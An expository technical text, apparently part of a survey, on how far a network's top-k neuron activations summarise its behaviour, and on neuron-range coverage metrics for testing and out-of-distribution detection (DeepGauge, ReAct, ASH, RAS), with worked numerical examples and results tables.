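In an automated comparison on ResNet-50, La Rosa and colleagues' method, which describes five ranges of a neuron's activation separately, reached a correlation of 0.15 with 15 concepts per neuron. The weighted sum scored much higher, but the comparison is not quite fair because La Rosa and colleagues' list of concepts lacks the animal species that ImageNet networks distinguish. Mu and Andreas's method, which uses the same kind of list but describes only the highest activations, reached 0.14. Describing the other ranges therefore helped only a little, perhaps because separate labels don't predict a neuron's value as directly as a formula does.

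## How well a network runs on its top-k neurons alone

Researchers can test a top-k summary by setting all but the k largest values in each layer to zero and measuring how much worse the model performs. To keep 99 per cent of their accuracy, recent gated language models need between a quarter and somewhat over half of their neurons, which is still thousands per layer. ReLU models need a much smaller share because most of their values are already zero.

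### How the test works

For each token, the researcher computes a layer's activations, keeps the top k and sets the rest to zero. The next layer works from this altered input, so errors can build up from layer to layer. The researcher then compares the model's loss or accuracy with that of the intact model.

Which gated neurons are in the top k depends on how they are ranked. Suppose three of them have the values 5, −4 and 2, and outgoing weights of length 0.5, 1 and 3. The top two are the first and third neurons by value, but the first and second by magnitude. Multiplying each magnitude by the length of the outgoing weights gives 2.5, 4 and 6, so the top two by this measure are the third and second. With ReLU, ranking by value and ranking by magnitude are the same because activations are never negative.

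The number of neurons kept can be fixed or vary with the token. A threshold keeps every value above a set magnitude, so it keeps more neurons for a token that activates many of them strongly. The threshold has to suit the layer, because magnitudes can differ widely between layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that the smallest magnitude in a top-k list grows about tenfold from the early to the late layers of Qwen 3. Another rule keeps the largest values until their magnitudes add up to a set share of the layer's total, which is similar to the preferred rule in *Summit*. According to *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, this rule and a fixed k give nearly the same accuracy when they set the same number of activations to zero.

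Some researchers also train models with the top-k rule in place. Training then adapts the weights to the rule, so the model's performance shows what a network can learn to do with k neurons. To test how well the top-k activations summarize an existing network, researchers have to zero the other activations after ordinary training.

### ReLU models

For a ReLU layer, k only needs to match the number of active neurons. Zhu and colleagues found that in Nemotron-H, about 7 per cent of the layer was active on average, and only 8 per cent in the densest of 256 batches of text. A much smaller squared-ReLU model, with 162 million parameters, had about 18 per cent positive values after training, so it would need to keep a larger share of its neurons.

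The active neurons differ from token to token. Li and colleagues found that about 93.5 per cent of neurons in the first layer of a T5 model were active less than a tenth of the time, but none was always inactive. One fixed list of neurons therefore wouldn't work for all inputs, even though a short list might be enough for each input.

An experiment on an object detector shows the importance of choosing the right neurons. In *Utilizing dynamic sparsity on pretrained DETR*, Sedghi, Subramoney and Kappel (2025) studied a model whose transformer layers use ReLU, with up to 97 per cent of values at zero on average. To save computation, they tried to predict which neurons would be off. A fixed rule that inferred the state of some neurons from others found only about 20 per cent of the neurons that were off. A small trained network that used each input to make its predictions found many more, and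 the researchers zeroed the neurons it predicted to be off.

| Neurons set to zero | Detection score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.399 |
| 82% | 0.394 |
| 91% | 0.329 |

With perfect predictions the score would have stayed at 0.399, so the drop in the last row must come from active neurons that were wrongly predicted to be inactive. The experiment is not quite a top-k test, because the network predicted whether small groups of neurons would be active, not how large their values would be.

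### Gated models

Gated neurons rarely output exact zeros, so any k smaller than the layer discards some nonzero values. *Universal Properties* defines a model's critical sparsity as the largest share of values it can lose while keeping at least 99 per cent of its original accuracy, averaged here over nine language tasks. The table compares ranking by the magnitude of the product with ranking by the gate's output alone. The last column is calculated from the product's critical sparsity.

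| Model | Neurons per layer | Can be zeroed, by product | Can be zeroed, by gate | Neurons left, by product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 6,912 | 50% | 23% | 3,400 |
| Gemma3-27B | 21,504 | 74% | 53% | 5,600 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 8,192 | 44% | 27% | 4,600 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 14,336 | 52% | 28% | 6,900 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4,864 | 47% | 17% | 2,600 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27,648 | 66% | 40% | 9,500 |

Ranking by the gate alone is clearly worse, presumably because it ignores the size of the other sum. The larger model in each family needs more neurons, though they make up a smaller share of its total. Li and colleagues found in 2022 that widening ReLU models likewise increased the number of active neurons while lowering their percentage. A list of fixed length therefore covers less of a wide layer, even if the layer is sparser.

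Further training can change the result. The version of Gemma3-27B trained to follow instructions can lose 84 per cent of its values, compared with 74 per cent for the version in the table. The result also depends on the task, so a value of k chosen on one task may be too small for another. For LLaDA-8B, a language model that fills in a whole text over several steps, critical sparsity was 51 per cent on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can identify what pronouns refer to, and 83 per cent on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning.

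Accuracy can also miss damage, because a model may still pick the right answer after its probabilities have changed. Perplexity is more sensitive to such changes. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues, 2024) zeroed values in Llama-3-8B whose magnitude fell below a threshold. Perplexity rose from 5.87 to 5.94 with 25 per cent of values zeroed, to 6.67 with 50 per cent and to 9.06 with 65 per cent. The paper's method, TEAL, is a harsher test than removing neurons alone, because it zeroes inputs to all the weight matrices, including those of attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens.

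*TopK-Guided* (Agarwalla and Lin, 2026) compares TEAL with WINA, which uses the weighted ranking described earlier and keeps a fixed number of values. The paper's own method starts from WINA but lets the share of zeros vary by up to one percentage point between tokens. It also removes fewer values from layers that are sensitive to removal, mostly early ones. The table shows perplexity, where lower is better.

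| Method | Llama-2-7B, 50% zeroed | Llama-2-7B, 70% | Llama-3-8B, 50% | Llama-3-8B, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEAL | 7.57 | 15.85 | 10.49 | 24.09 |
| WINA | 7.34 | 10.72 | 10.52 | 27.78 |
| TopK-Guided | 7.32 | 10.15 | 10.46 | 21.55 |

The evidence for including the weights in the ranking is mixed. WINA did much better than TEAL on Llama-2-7B at 70 per cent. On Llama-3-8B it had higher perplexity than TEAL but also higher average accuracy (55.3 against 52.6 per cent). WINA also rotates the residual stream before ranking, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

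Shabalin and Piotrowski tested lists closer to a length that a person could read. In each layer of Gemma 3 4B, they kept only the 32, 64 or 128 neurons with the largest magnitudes out of 10,240 (64 is about 0.6 per cent). The model's predictions then differed greatly from the original ones, and the layers' outputs were further from the true ones than the mean output would have been. The researchers think the likely cause is a normalisation step after the neurons, which can scale a small, incomplete output back up to full size.

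They then trained a linear map to correct the output of each pruned layer. With this correction, the model's predictions were closer to the original than those of a model using transcoders, which are wider, sparsely active layers trained to imitate the original ones. Its layer outputs were still less accurate. The largest values therefore seem to carry much of the information needed for prediction. But the 64 neurons did badly without the map, which has about 6.5 million weights per layer (2,560 × 2,560) and was trained partly to match the original predictions.

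### What the top tenth holds

The distribution of neuron values helps to explain why short lists of top neurons perform poorly. Liu and colleagues found that neuron values in Llama-3-8B roughly follow a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, so their magnitudes are roughly exponentially distributed. The same explanation applies to the positive values of a ReLU layer if they are exponentially distributed.

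If the mean is 1, the share of values above a threshold t is e⁻ᵗ. To keep a share q, the threshold must be t = ln(1/q). Integrating over the values above it gives

share of the sum = q(1 + t)

share of the sum of squares = q(1 + t + t²/2)

For the top tenth, t is 2.303. These neurons hold 0.1 × 3.303 = 33 per cent of the sum and 0.1 × 5.954 = 60 per cent of the sum of squares.

| Share of neurons kept | Share of the sum | Share of the sum of squares | Typical relative error |
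|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 16% | 0.92 |
| 10% | 33% | 60% | 0.64 |
| 30% | 66% | 88% | 0.35 |
| 50% | 85% | 97% | 0.18 |

The last column gives the error as a fraction of the neurons' full combined output. It assumes that the neurons' outgoing weight vectors have equal lengths and unrelated directions, so the error is the square root of the missing share of the squared activations. Under this assumption, keeping only the top tenth of neurons leaves an error almost two thirds as large as the full output. If the dropped contributions all point in the same direction, as in the earlier seven-neuron example, the error can be larger, and the missing share of the summed activations is a better guide to it.

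The choice of k therefore depends on whether the sum or the sum of squares matters. Keeping 90 per cent of the sum of squares takes about a third of the neurons, while keeping 90 per cent of the sum takes 59 per cent of them. The exponential distribution has no natural cutoff, because the amounts by which values exceed any threshold follow the same distribution. A summary should therefore give both k and the share that the top k neurons cover.

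The number of neurons that are on matters just as much. In a ReLU layer of 10,000 neurons with 7 per cent on, the top tenth of the positive values is 70 neurons. In a gated layer of the same width, the top tenth is 1,000. A top-50 list for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B would hold about 2 per cent of the sum and 8 per cent of the sum of squares. Real values may not be exactly exponential, and the top neurons would hold more if the tails were heavier. It is therefore better to measure the shares where possible.

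### Models trained with top-k

Models trained with the top-k rule can work with far fewer active neurons. *Spark Transformer* (You, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained with the same data and procedure as Gemma-2 2B but with only 8 per cent of neurons active, or 1,106 of 13,824 per layer. It came close to the original on standard benchmarks. In shorter training runs, adding only top-k to the original design or switching it to ReLU reduced quality more than Spark Transformer's design did.

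Their model estimates a threshold from the mean and standard deviation of each token's values, which avoids sorting them. It subtracts the threshold from every value and sets negative results to zero, which amounts to a ReLU whose bias adapts to each token. Keeping 8 per cent of the neurons requires a threshold about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. The model computes these values from only 1,024 of the 2,304 numbers that enter the layer, then multiplies them by a second sum computed from the remaining numbers, so the neurons it keeps may not be those that would have the largest final values.

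*On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* (2026) replaced ReLU with top-k in two small models. With 10 per cent of units active, an image classifier's accuracy changed by an average of −0.04 percentage points and a language model's perplexity by an average of −0.1 per cent, both within the variation between training runs. With 3 per cent active, the classifier's accuracy fell by 3.5 points in the narrowest version and by 1.8 in the widest, which had four times as many units in the layer. This suggests that the number of active units matters as well as their share.

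Li and colleagues had obtained a similar result with a vision transformer. Trained with only the top 128 of its 3,072 neurons active, it classified 74.83 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 74.85 per cent for the ordinary version. When 80 per cent of the training labels were random, the top-128 model classified 30.8 per cent correctly and the ordinary one 25.4 per cent. Limiting the number of active neurons can therefore also keep a model from memorising wrong labels.

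Training can encourage sparsity without fixing k. Cetin and colleagues report that a mild penalty raised the share of zeros above 99 per cent with a negligible effect on downstream performance. *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (2026) added a penalty on gate values partway through training and found that the loss barely rose even beyond 90 per cent zeros. Larger models were easier to make sparse. If one can choose how a model is trained, this may be a more practical way to get short lists of active neurons than pruning afterwards, since the number of active neurons can still vary between tokens.

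### Large values that hardly vary

Some activations are so large that they dominate any ranking by magnitude, yet they carry little information about the input. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a few activations that can be 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur in dimensions 1,415 and 2,533 of the residual stream, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They stay largely constant across inputs and function like biases that the model needs.

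*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) later found that this stability extends across layers in Qwen3-4B. It traced the massive activation to one layer, after which the affected token's vector keeps nearly the same size and direction through the middle layers and across inputs from different tasks.

These nearly constant values would count as essential in a top-k test, since zeroing them harms the model. Replacing each value with its mean for that kind of token, instead of zero, avoids this because it changes nearly constant values very little but still removes the information from values that depend on the text.

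Massive values also distort rules based on a share of the total. If one value is 1,000 and 999 others are 1, the largest makes up just over half of the total, so a rule that keeps half would drop all the others. *Universal Properties* suggests that this effect may explain some unusually high sparsity in the gates of Gemma3-27B, and warns that thresholds set on such values may be unstable for unfamiliar inputs.

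Liu and colleagues found that most of the damage from zeroing values while a model processes its prompt came from the first tokens, so they left those tokens intact. They link this damage to the strong attention on the first tokens, which Sun and colleagues trace to massive activations. A test that prunes every token may therefore understate how well top-k lists work for ordinary text.

### Why the names are not enough

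A network that runs well on its top-k neurons still uses their values and outgoing weights, so knowing which neurons are in the top k is not enough to determine its output. Suppose the top two neurons have outgoing weights of 1 and −1. They add 3 to the output if their values are 4 and 1, but subtract 3 if their values are 1 and 4.

Describing a neuron by the text that activates it most can miss information that its values carry. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons whose values reveal whether a text contains a particular two-word phrase. Across 1,500 phrases, the selected neurons separated texts with and without the phrase with an average score of 0.988, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Yet the text that activated the selected neuron most almost never contained the phrase. For transcoder features, the top-activating text contained the phrase in 76 per cent of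 cases.

The researchers also ran an automated test of how interpretable neuron activations are. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from the top of their activation range, but noticeably worse when the examples covered the whole range. This matters for top-k lists because a neuron can rank high for one token even when its activation is far below its own maximum. The longer the list has to be for the model to run well, the more such neurons it is likely to include.

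## Upper and lower bounds in testing and in detecting unfamiliar inputs

Software testers measure how thoroughly tests exercise a program by the share of its code that the tests run. This doesn't work for a neural network, which runs nearly all its code for every input, so researchers instead check whether the tests push neurons outside their usual range of values. The same check can detect inputs unlike the training data. Most of these methods focus on high values. Unusual inputs also push many neurons unusually low, but ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so most of these drops don't show in its output.

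### The DeepGauge measures

DeepXplore, a testing tool that Pei and colleagues published in 2017, introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that exceed a chosen threshold for at least one test input. In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) objected that one threshold can't suit all neurons, since some have a high mean activation and vary little while others have a low mean and vary a lot. They ran the training data through the network and recorded each neuron's lowest and highest value. Three of their measures use this range. Two others, including the coverage measure from the first section, use top-k lists.

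| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | Share of sections that at least one test reaches, after dividing each neuron's range into k equal sections |
| Boundary coverage | (neurons above their maximum + neurons below their minimum) / (2 × all neurons) |
| Strong activation coverage | Neurons above their maximum / all neurons |
| Top-k coverage | Neurons among the top k of their layer for at least one test / all neurons |
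| Top-k patterns | Number of different combinations of top-k lists, one list per layer, that the tests produce |

One test is enough to count a neuron as above its maximum or below its minimum.

Suppose the four pictures in the first section's table are the training data, and a test picture gives the neurons pre-activations of 2.5, 1.5, −3.5 and 1.0. Neuron 1 is below its minimum of 3.1, neuron 2 is above its maximum of 1.2, neuron 3 is below its minimum of −3.0, and neuron 4 is within its range. Boundary coverage is 3/8, or 37.5 per cent, and strong activation coverage is 1/4, or 25 per cent. After ReLU, neuron 3's training minimum and test value are both zero, so it no longer counts, and boundary coverage drops to 25 per cent. Neuron 1 still counts because it was never off in the training data.

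Ma and colleagues added a separate measure for the upper end and the two top-k measures because interpretability research had suggested that very active neurons may carry useful learned patterns. They mentioned ReLU only as a possible reason why, in their results, tests pushed neurons above the maximum more often than below the minimum. They left combining very active and very inactive neurons to future work.

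### Results on ImageNet

Ma and colleagues tested two ReLU image classifiers, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They then added an equal number of adversarial images, which are copies slightly changed to make the network misclassify them. They generated these with three methods. FGSM changes every pixel in one step along the sign of the gradient, BIM takes many smaller steps, and CW searches for a very small change that still causes a misclassification.

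On the original photographs, top-1 coverage was 58.8 per cent for VGG-19 and 26.8 per cent for ResNet-50, so nearly three quarters of ResNet-50's neurons were never the most active in their layer. Full coverage may not be possible, because a neuron with a small activation scale might not be the most active for any input.

The 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 different top-1 patterns in both networks. Each pattern consists of the most active neuron in every layer, and with 25 layers in one network and 176 in the other, almost no two photographs share a pattern. The count can't exceed the number of photographs, so it had almost no room to rise at k = 2 and k = 3, where it was still 4,999. Adding the BIM images raised it to 9,989 and 9,998, mostly because this doubled the number of images. The count is more useful for small networks. In LeNet-1, a digit classifier with 52 neurons, 10,000 pictures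 produced only 76 top-1 patterns.

The number of images also limits k-multisection coverage. Each photograph reaches at most one section of each neuron's range, so 5,000 photographs can cover at most half of a neuron's 10,000 sections. The maximum possible coverage was therefore 50 per cent, and the results were 13.5 per cent for VGG-19 and 22.8 per cent for ResNet-50.

### Neurons below their training minimum

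Ma and colleagues don't report how many neurons fell below their minimum, but their tables contain enough to work it out. Boundary coverage is the average of the shares above and below the range, and strong activation coverage is the share above, so

share below the minimum = 2 × boundary coverage − strong activation coverage

The "below" columns in this table come from that calculation. Their values could be off by about 0.15 percentage points because the published figures are rounded.

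| Test images | VGG-19, above | VGG-19, below | ResNet-50, above | ResNet-50, below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 4.6% | 1.0% | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| With FGSM | 10.5% | 6.9% | 7.0% | 6.8% |
| With BIM | 9.8% | 5.0% | 13.1% | 9.9% |
| With CW | 4.7% | 1.1% | 5.4% | 4.0% |

Adding the BIM images nearly triples the share of neurons below their minimum in ResNet-50 and raises it fivefold in VGG-19. With FGSM, the share in ResNet-50 rises by 3.3 percentage points at the lower end and 2.3 at the upper end, so measuring only the upper end would miss more than half of the change. The CW images are also designed to cause errors but hardly affect either end, so a network can evidently fail while nearly all its neurons stay within their usual range.

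Whether a neuron can fall below its training minimum depends on whether its value is read before or after ReLU. After ReLU, values can't go below zero, so only neurons that were above zero for every training picture can fall below their minimum. A whole channel meets this condition more easily than a single position, because a channel's mean is zero only if its entire map is zero. Before ReLU, any neuron can fall below its minimum. The same is true where ResNet-50 adds a block's input to its output, since ReLU comes after the addition.

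*DeepGauge* doesn't specify which layers it covers. Its totals of 16,168 neurons for VGG-19 and 94,059 for ResNet-50 match a count of one value per channel, layer by layer, in the standard versions of these networks in Keras, the software library it used. This strongly suggests that Ma and colleagues counted that way. If they did, about 73 per cent of the ResNet-50 values are taken before a ReLU, while all the VGG-19 values except the 1,000 class probabilities are taken after one.

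Ma and colleagues' results with wider ranges also fit this explanation. They extended each neuron's range by half a standard deviation at both ends and repeated the measurements. The same calculation then gives zero neurons below the range in VGG-19, to within rounding, for all four sets of images. In ResNet-50 it still gives 0.9 per cent for the originals and 3.7 per cent with BIM. A VGG-19 neuron with a slightly positive minimum can only drop the short distance to zero, whereas ResNet-50's values before ReLU can drop much further. Recording only post-activations would miss almost all of these large drops.

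### Whether coverage tracks defects

Ma and colleagues argue that higher coverage may mean a better chance of finding defects, because coverage rose when they added adversarial images. But adding images can never lower these measures, and the experiment had no comparison group of new images that the network classifies correctly. Later studies tested the link more directly.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, used DeepHunter, a tool that alters images at random and keeps those that raise coverage. They retrained image classifiers on misclassified images that raised coverage and, separately, on misclassified images that didn't. The two groups of retrained models did not differ significantly on any of 11 quality measures (p-values from 0.079 to 0.487). This doesn't rule out a small benefit, but it gives no reason to prefer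 images that raise coverage. Gradient-based attacks also found significantly more failures than DeepHunter did. But retraining on those attacks did not repair the failures DeepHunter had found, so the two methods seem to find different weaknesses.

Other work measures how much neurons change instead of whether they leave a range. Huang, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing*, cite several studies in which higher coverage did not come with a higher rate of detected faults. They slightly rotate, blur or otherwise alter each test image and add up the absolute changes in the most sensitive neurons, so a drop counts as much as a rise. In one experiment with LeNet-1, they selected the 5 per cent of images with the largest totals, and the network misclassified 81.8 per cent of them. They report that this rate is 20 per cent higher than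 the rate for the methods they compared it to.

A newer measure, Neural Coverage (NLC), also treats both directions alike. It adds up how strongly the neurons in a layer vary, individually and together, without using thresholds. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that this makes it an unreliable measure of coverage. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with the values 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set tests everything that the smaller one did. NLC's developers had proposed ignoring tests that lower the result, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, and Kim and colleagues found differences of up to 10.42 per cent. NLC also has no upper limit, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

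*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, still lists the relation between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

### Coverage in language models

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested these measures on language models, including Llama-2, BERT and T5. They counted both the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers and the values inside those layers as neurons, and averaged each neuron's value over all tokens. They left out the top-k measures because sorting every layer takes too much computation.

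They compared 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly with the same texts plus adversarial versions. The table shows results for one of their attacks, which changes individual characters. The "below" columns again come from the formula above.

| Model | Originals, above | Originals, below | With adversarial texts, above | With adversarial texts, below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 45.1% | 44.9% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
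| BERT | 49.9% | 49.3% | 70.1% | 70.1% |
| T5 | 49.8% | 49.6% | 70.2% | 68.4% |

Unlike in the image classifiers, departures above and below the neurons' ranges are almost equally common. This is plausible because many of the values can be negative, so they can fall as far as they rise. The upper-end measure therefore misses about half of the departures. Leaving the range is also not in itself a sign of error, since nearly half of the neurons exceeded their maximum on original texts that the models classified correctly.

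Ren and colleagues also tested texts with similar small changes that did not alter the model's answer, a comparison group that *DeepGauge* lacked. Across all the measures, adversarial texts increased coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than these harmless changes did. The lower bound separated the two no better than the upper bound. In models that generate text from left to right, such as Llama-2, the share above the maximum rose by 21.8 points with harmless changes and 22.6 with adversarial ones. The calculated increases in the share below the minimum are 21.4 and 21.6 points.

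Coverage was slightly more useful for generating tests. Random changes produced 1,589 adversarial texts in 10,000 attempts. The number rose to 1,801 when texts that raised strong activation coverage were kept as starting points for further changes. Using boundary coverage, which also includes the lower end, gave 1,815, so the lower end made almost no difference. Combining three measures gave 2,045.

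The measures did better at recognising varied test sets, ranking them in the expected order in 44 of 56 cases. But Ren and colleagues took this way of ranking test sets from the original NLC study, and Kim and colleagues dispute it because coverage is not the same as diversity.

*RACC* (2026) measures how well a set of prompts covers safety-related concepts in a language model's internal activations, rather than how well it covers single neurons. Under its principles, harmless prompts should add nothing to coverage, and prompts that can trigger harmful behaviour should matter most.

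### Minimum and maximum as an alarm

A neuron's range can also be used to detect unfamiliar inputs while a network is in use. In 2020, Henzinger and colleagues proposed monitors that store each neuron's minimum and maximum and flag inputs that produce values outside that range. Unlike a top-k list, such a monitor can detect unusually low activations, but it has to read pre-activations to detect unusually strong suppression.

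The results for language models suggest that such an alarm would go off too often if it covered every neuron. Suppose a model has 100,000 neurons and 45 per cent of them exceed their maximum at least once in 5,000 ordinary texts. There would be at least 45,000 crossings, an average of at least nine per text, without counting any at the lower end. A practical monitor would need wider ranges, fewer neurons or a minimum number of crossings before it goes off.

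### Clipping high values and dropping low ones

Other detectors change the values in the last hidden layer and then compute a score that should be higher for familiar inputs. A common choice is the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all class scores. It is close to the highest class score when that score is well above the others.

ReAct (2021) caps every activation at a limit taken from the training data. According to Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ReAct builds on the observation that unfamiliar inputs often cause abnormally high activations, which make the network overconfident. VRA (2023) keeps the cap and adds a lower limit. This lower limit widens the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, according to Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026) in *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling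 for Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

ASH, also from 2023, does nearly the opposite of ReAct, because it keeps an input's highest values and sets the rest to zero. One version, ASH-P, stops there and is in effect a top-k summary of the layer. Another, ASH-S, also multiplies the remaining values by eʳ, where

r = sum of all values / sum of the values kept

SCALE, a later method, multiplies all the values by eʳ and removes none.

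An invented example uses a layer of four neurons whose outgoing weights to the predicted class are all 1, and ignores the other classes. A familiar input gives the values 3, 2, 2 and 1, and an unfamiliar one gives 10, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. In this example, the cap is 3, VRA sets values below 0.75 to zero, and ASH keeps only the highest value.

| Method | Score of the familiar input | Score of the unfamiliar input |
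|---|---|---|
| No change | 8 | 11.5 |
| ReAct | 8 | 4.5 |
| VRA | 8 | 3 |
| ASH-P | 3 | 10 |
| ASH-S | 43 | 32 |
| SCALE | 115 | 36 |

Without any change, the unfamiliar input looks more familiar than the familiar one. ReAct corrects this by capping the value of 10, and VRA widens the gap by also removing the three small values. ASH-P keeps the abnormal value, so the order stays wrong. ASH-S and SCALE correct the order because r is larger when the activation is spread over many neurons (2.67 against 1.15). In this example, the small contribution of the other neurons identifies the unfamiliar input, and a list of the highest values would not show it.

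Guglielmo and Masana, who developed RAS, compared most of these methods, but not VRA, on several networks. The table gives the probability, in per cent, that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing would give 50. ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and the other networks were trained on ImageNet.

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
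|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score alone | 90.0 | 84.0 | 76.8 | 59.4 | 72.4 |
| ReAct | 89.3 | 87.2 | 84.3 | 80.9 | 79.1 |
| ASH-P | 89.5 | 85.4 | 63.2 | 16.9 | 22.3 |
| ASH-S | 82.9 | 89.7 | 56.2 | 26.9 | 22.7 |
| SCALE | 85.2 | 90.4 | 59.1 | 65.2 | 68.6 |
| RAS | 90.2 | 86.6 | 83.8 | 84.9 | 81.5 |

The two ResNets apply ReLU in the last hidden layer. SCALE and ASH-S did best in ResNet-50. With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar inputs, ASH-S wrongly accepted 35 per cent of unfamiliar ones, compared with 50 per cent for the energy score alone. But in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, both methods did worse than making no change, so ReLU alone doesn't guarantee that they work. Guglielmo and Masana point out that the theory behind SCALE requires familiar inputs to have a higher ratio of mean to standard deviation. This condition did not hold in three of the four main benchmarks,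 all of which use ReLU networks.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) also found little general benefit from applying ASH-S and ReAct to two convolutional networks, at the feature map before the last max-pooling layer. ASH-S, which kept the largest 35 per cent of values and rescaled them, made little difference on average. ReAct, which capped values at the 90th percentile, worsened the average result for every score tested, although it helped in some individual cases.

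Averaging a channel's map can also hide useful extremes, as in the first section's example of a channel that is high at only one position. *DAVIS* (2026) therefore uses each channel's maximum and variance to detect unfamiliar inputs.

### Unfamiliar inputs with extreme values on both sides

ASH mostly fails on the other three networks in the comparison, which don't apply ReLU in the last hidden layer. Its results for ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16 are far below 50, so it usually ranks unfamiliar inputs as more familiar than familiar ones. *CORE* (2026) reports a milder failure, close to guessing, for the same type of transformer on ImageNet, and attributes it to ASH's assumption that activations are sparse, as they are after ReLU.

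Negative values also distort the ratio r. If the values are 4, −3, 1 and −1.5, they add up to 0.5. Keeping only the highest value gives r = 0.5 / 4 = 0.125, although with ReLU r can never be below 1. Kim, Yoon and Jin found that on several networks of this kind, unfamiliar inputs produce more extreme values than familiar ones, both positive and negative. They therefore use the magnitude of each value to calculate r, which gives 9.5 / 4 = 2.375 in the example. An earlier remedy was to apply ReLU before calculating r. Kim, Yoon and Jin report more consistent improvements with magnitudes, which suggests that the negative values contain useful information.

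They also use the sign of each neuron's contribution, which is the neuron's value times its outgoing weight to the predicted class. If three neurons contribute 5, 2 and −1, the share that counts against the class is 1 / (5 + 2 + 1), or 12.5 per cent. This share tended to be larger for unfamiliar inputs on every network they examined, including those with ReLU. They subtract a multiple of it from r, which lowers the score of inputs with much evidence against the predicted class. With this addition, their method matched or outperformed comparable methods that use training data, though it uses none.

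RAS handles negative values by discarding the original magnitudes. It sorts an input's values and replaces the highest with the average highest value in the training data, the second highest with the average second highest, and so on down to the lowest. Every input then has the same set of values, and only the order of the neurons distinguishes one input from another. Guglielmo and Masana found that this largely preserved classification accuracy, so the complete order in the last hidden layer seems to contain most of the information needed for classification. They also tested the increases and decreases in value separately, and each helped detect unfamiliar inputs.

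## What the most inhibiting inputs show

Hamblin and colleagues question the use of finding a neuron's most inhibiting inputs, because ReLU discards how far the neuron falls below zero. They also point out that the most inhibiting images often seem unrelated to the most exciting ones. In the first layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier with ReLU, the two sets are roughly opposites and mark the ends of a scale. For example, a feature that responds to orange above black is most inhibited by black above orange. In later layers, the pairing looks arbitrary.

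### Guessing the opposite

Hamblin and colleagues tested this impression on 48 people, using 15 features from each of three InceptionV1 layers (the first, a middle one and a late one). The features were weighted combinations of a layer's channels instead of single channels, because earlier work had found such combinations easy to interpret. The researchers measured the values before ReLU.

For each feature, participants saw six image patches that strongly excited it, along with nine candidate patches. One candidate was the most exciting patch of all and another was the most inhibiting. The other seven had moderate values for the feature but activated the layer strongly overall, so participants couldn't dismiss them as empty background. Participants picked the exciting patch first, then the inhibiting one, and saw the correct answers after each trial.

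They were good at finding the new exciting patch in all three layers. They found the most inhibiting patch significantly more often in the first layer than in the other two (p about 0.00001).

The result shows that people can't easily infer what inhibits a late feature from what excites it. The inhibiting images could still have something in common, since participants never saw several of them for the same feature. For example, if cats inhibited a snow detector, people probably wouldn't guess that from pictures of snow, but they might notice it if they saw ten of the inhibiting images together.

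### Images that excite and inhibit at once

Hamblin and colleagues propose studying maximally tense images instead, which strongly excite and strongly inhibit a feature at the same time. To find them, they divide the feature's value into contributions from the units of an earlier layer:

contribution of a unit = unit's value × gradient of the feature's value with respect to that unit

If the earlier layer feeds the feature directly, the gradient is simply the weight. Let E⁺ be the sum of the positive contributions and E⁻ the total size of the negative ones. Then

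feature's value before ReLU ≈ E⁺ − E⁻

The two sides of the approximation can differ because of biases and the ReLUs in between. In tests on 20 class scores in each of several image classifiers, the correlation between the two sides was close to 1 for most layers but fell sharply for contributions from the pixels. Batch normalisation also lowered the correlation, so the method is less reliable for the many networks that use it.

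The invented numbers below show why tense images are useful. The last column is the output the feature would have without its negative contributions.

| Image | E⁺ | E⁻ | Before ReLU | After ReLU | After ReLU, without inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most exciting | 10 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Most inhibiting | 1 | 10 | −9 | 0 | 1 |
| Blank wall | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Tense | 9 | 9.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 9 |

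Inhibition changes the output by 9 for the tense image but only by 1 for the most inhibiting image, which contains little excitation to suppress. The most inhibiting image is therefore a poor example of how the negative weights affect the network's output.

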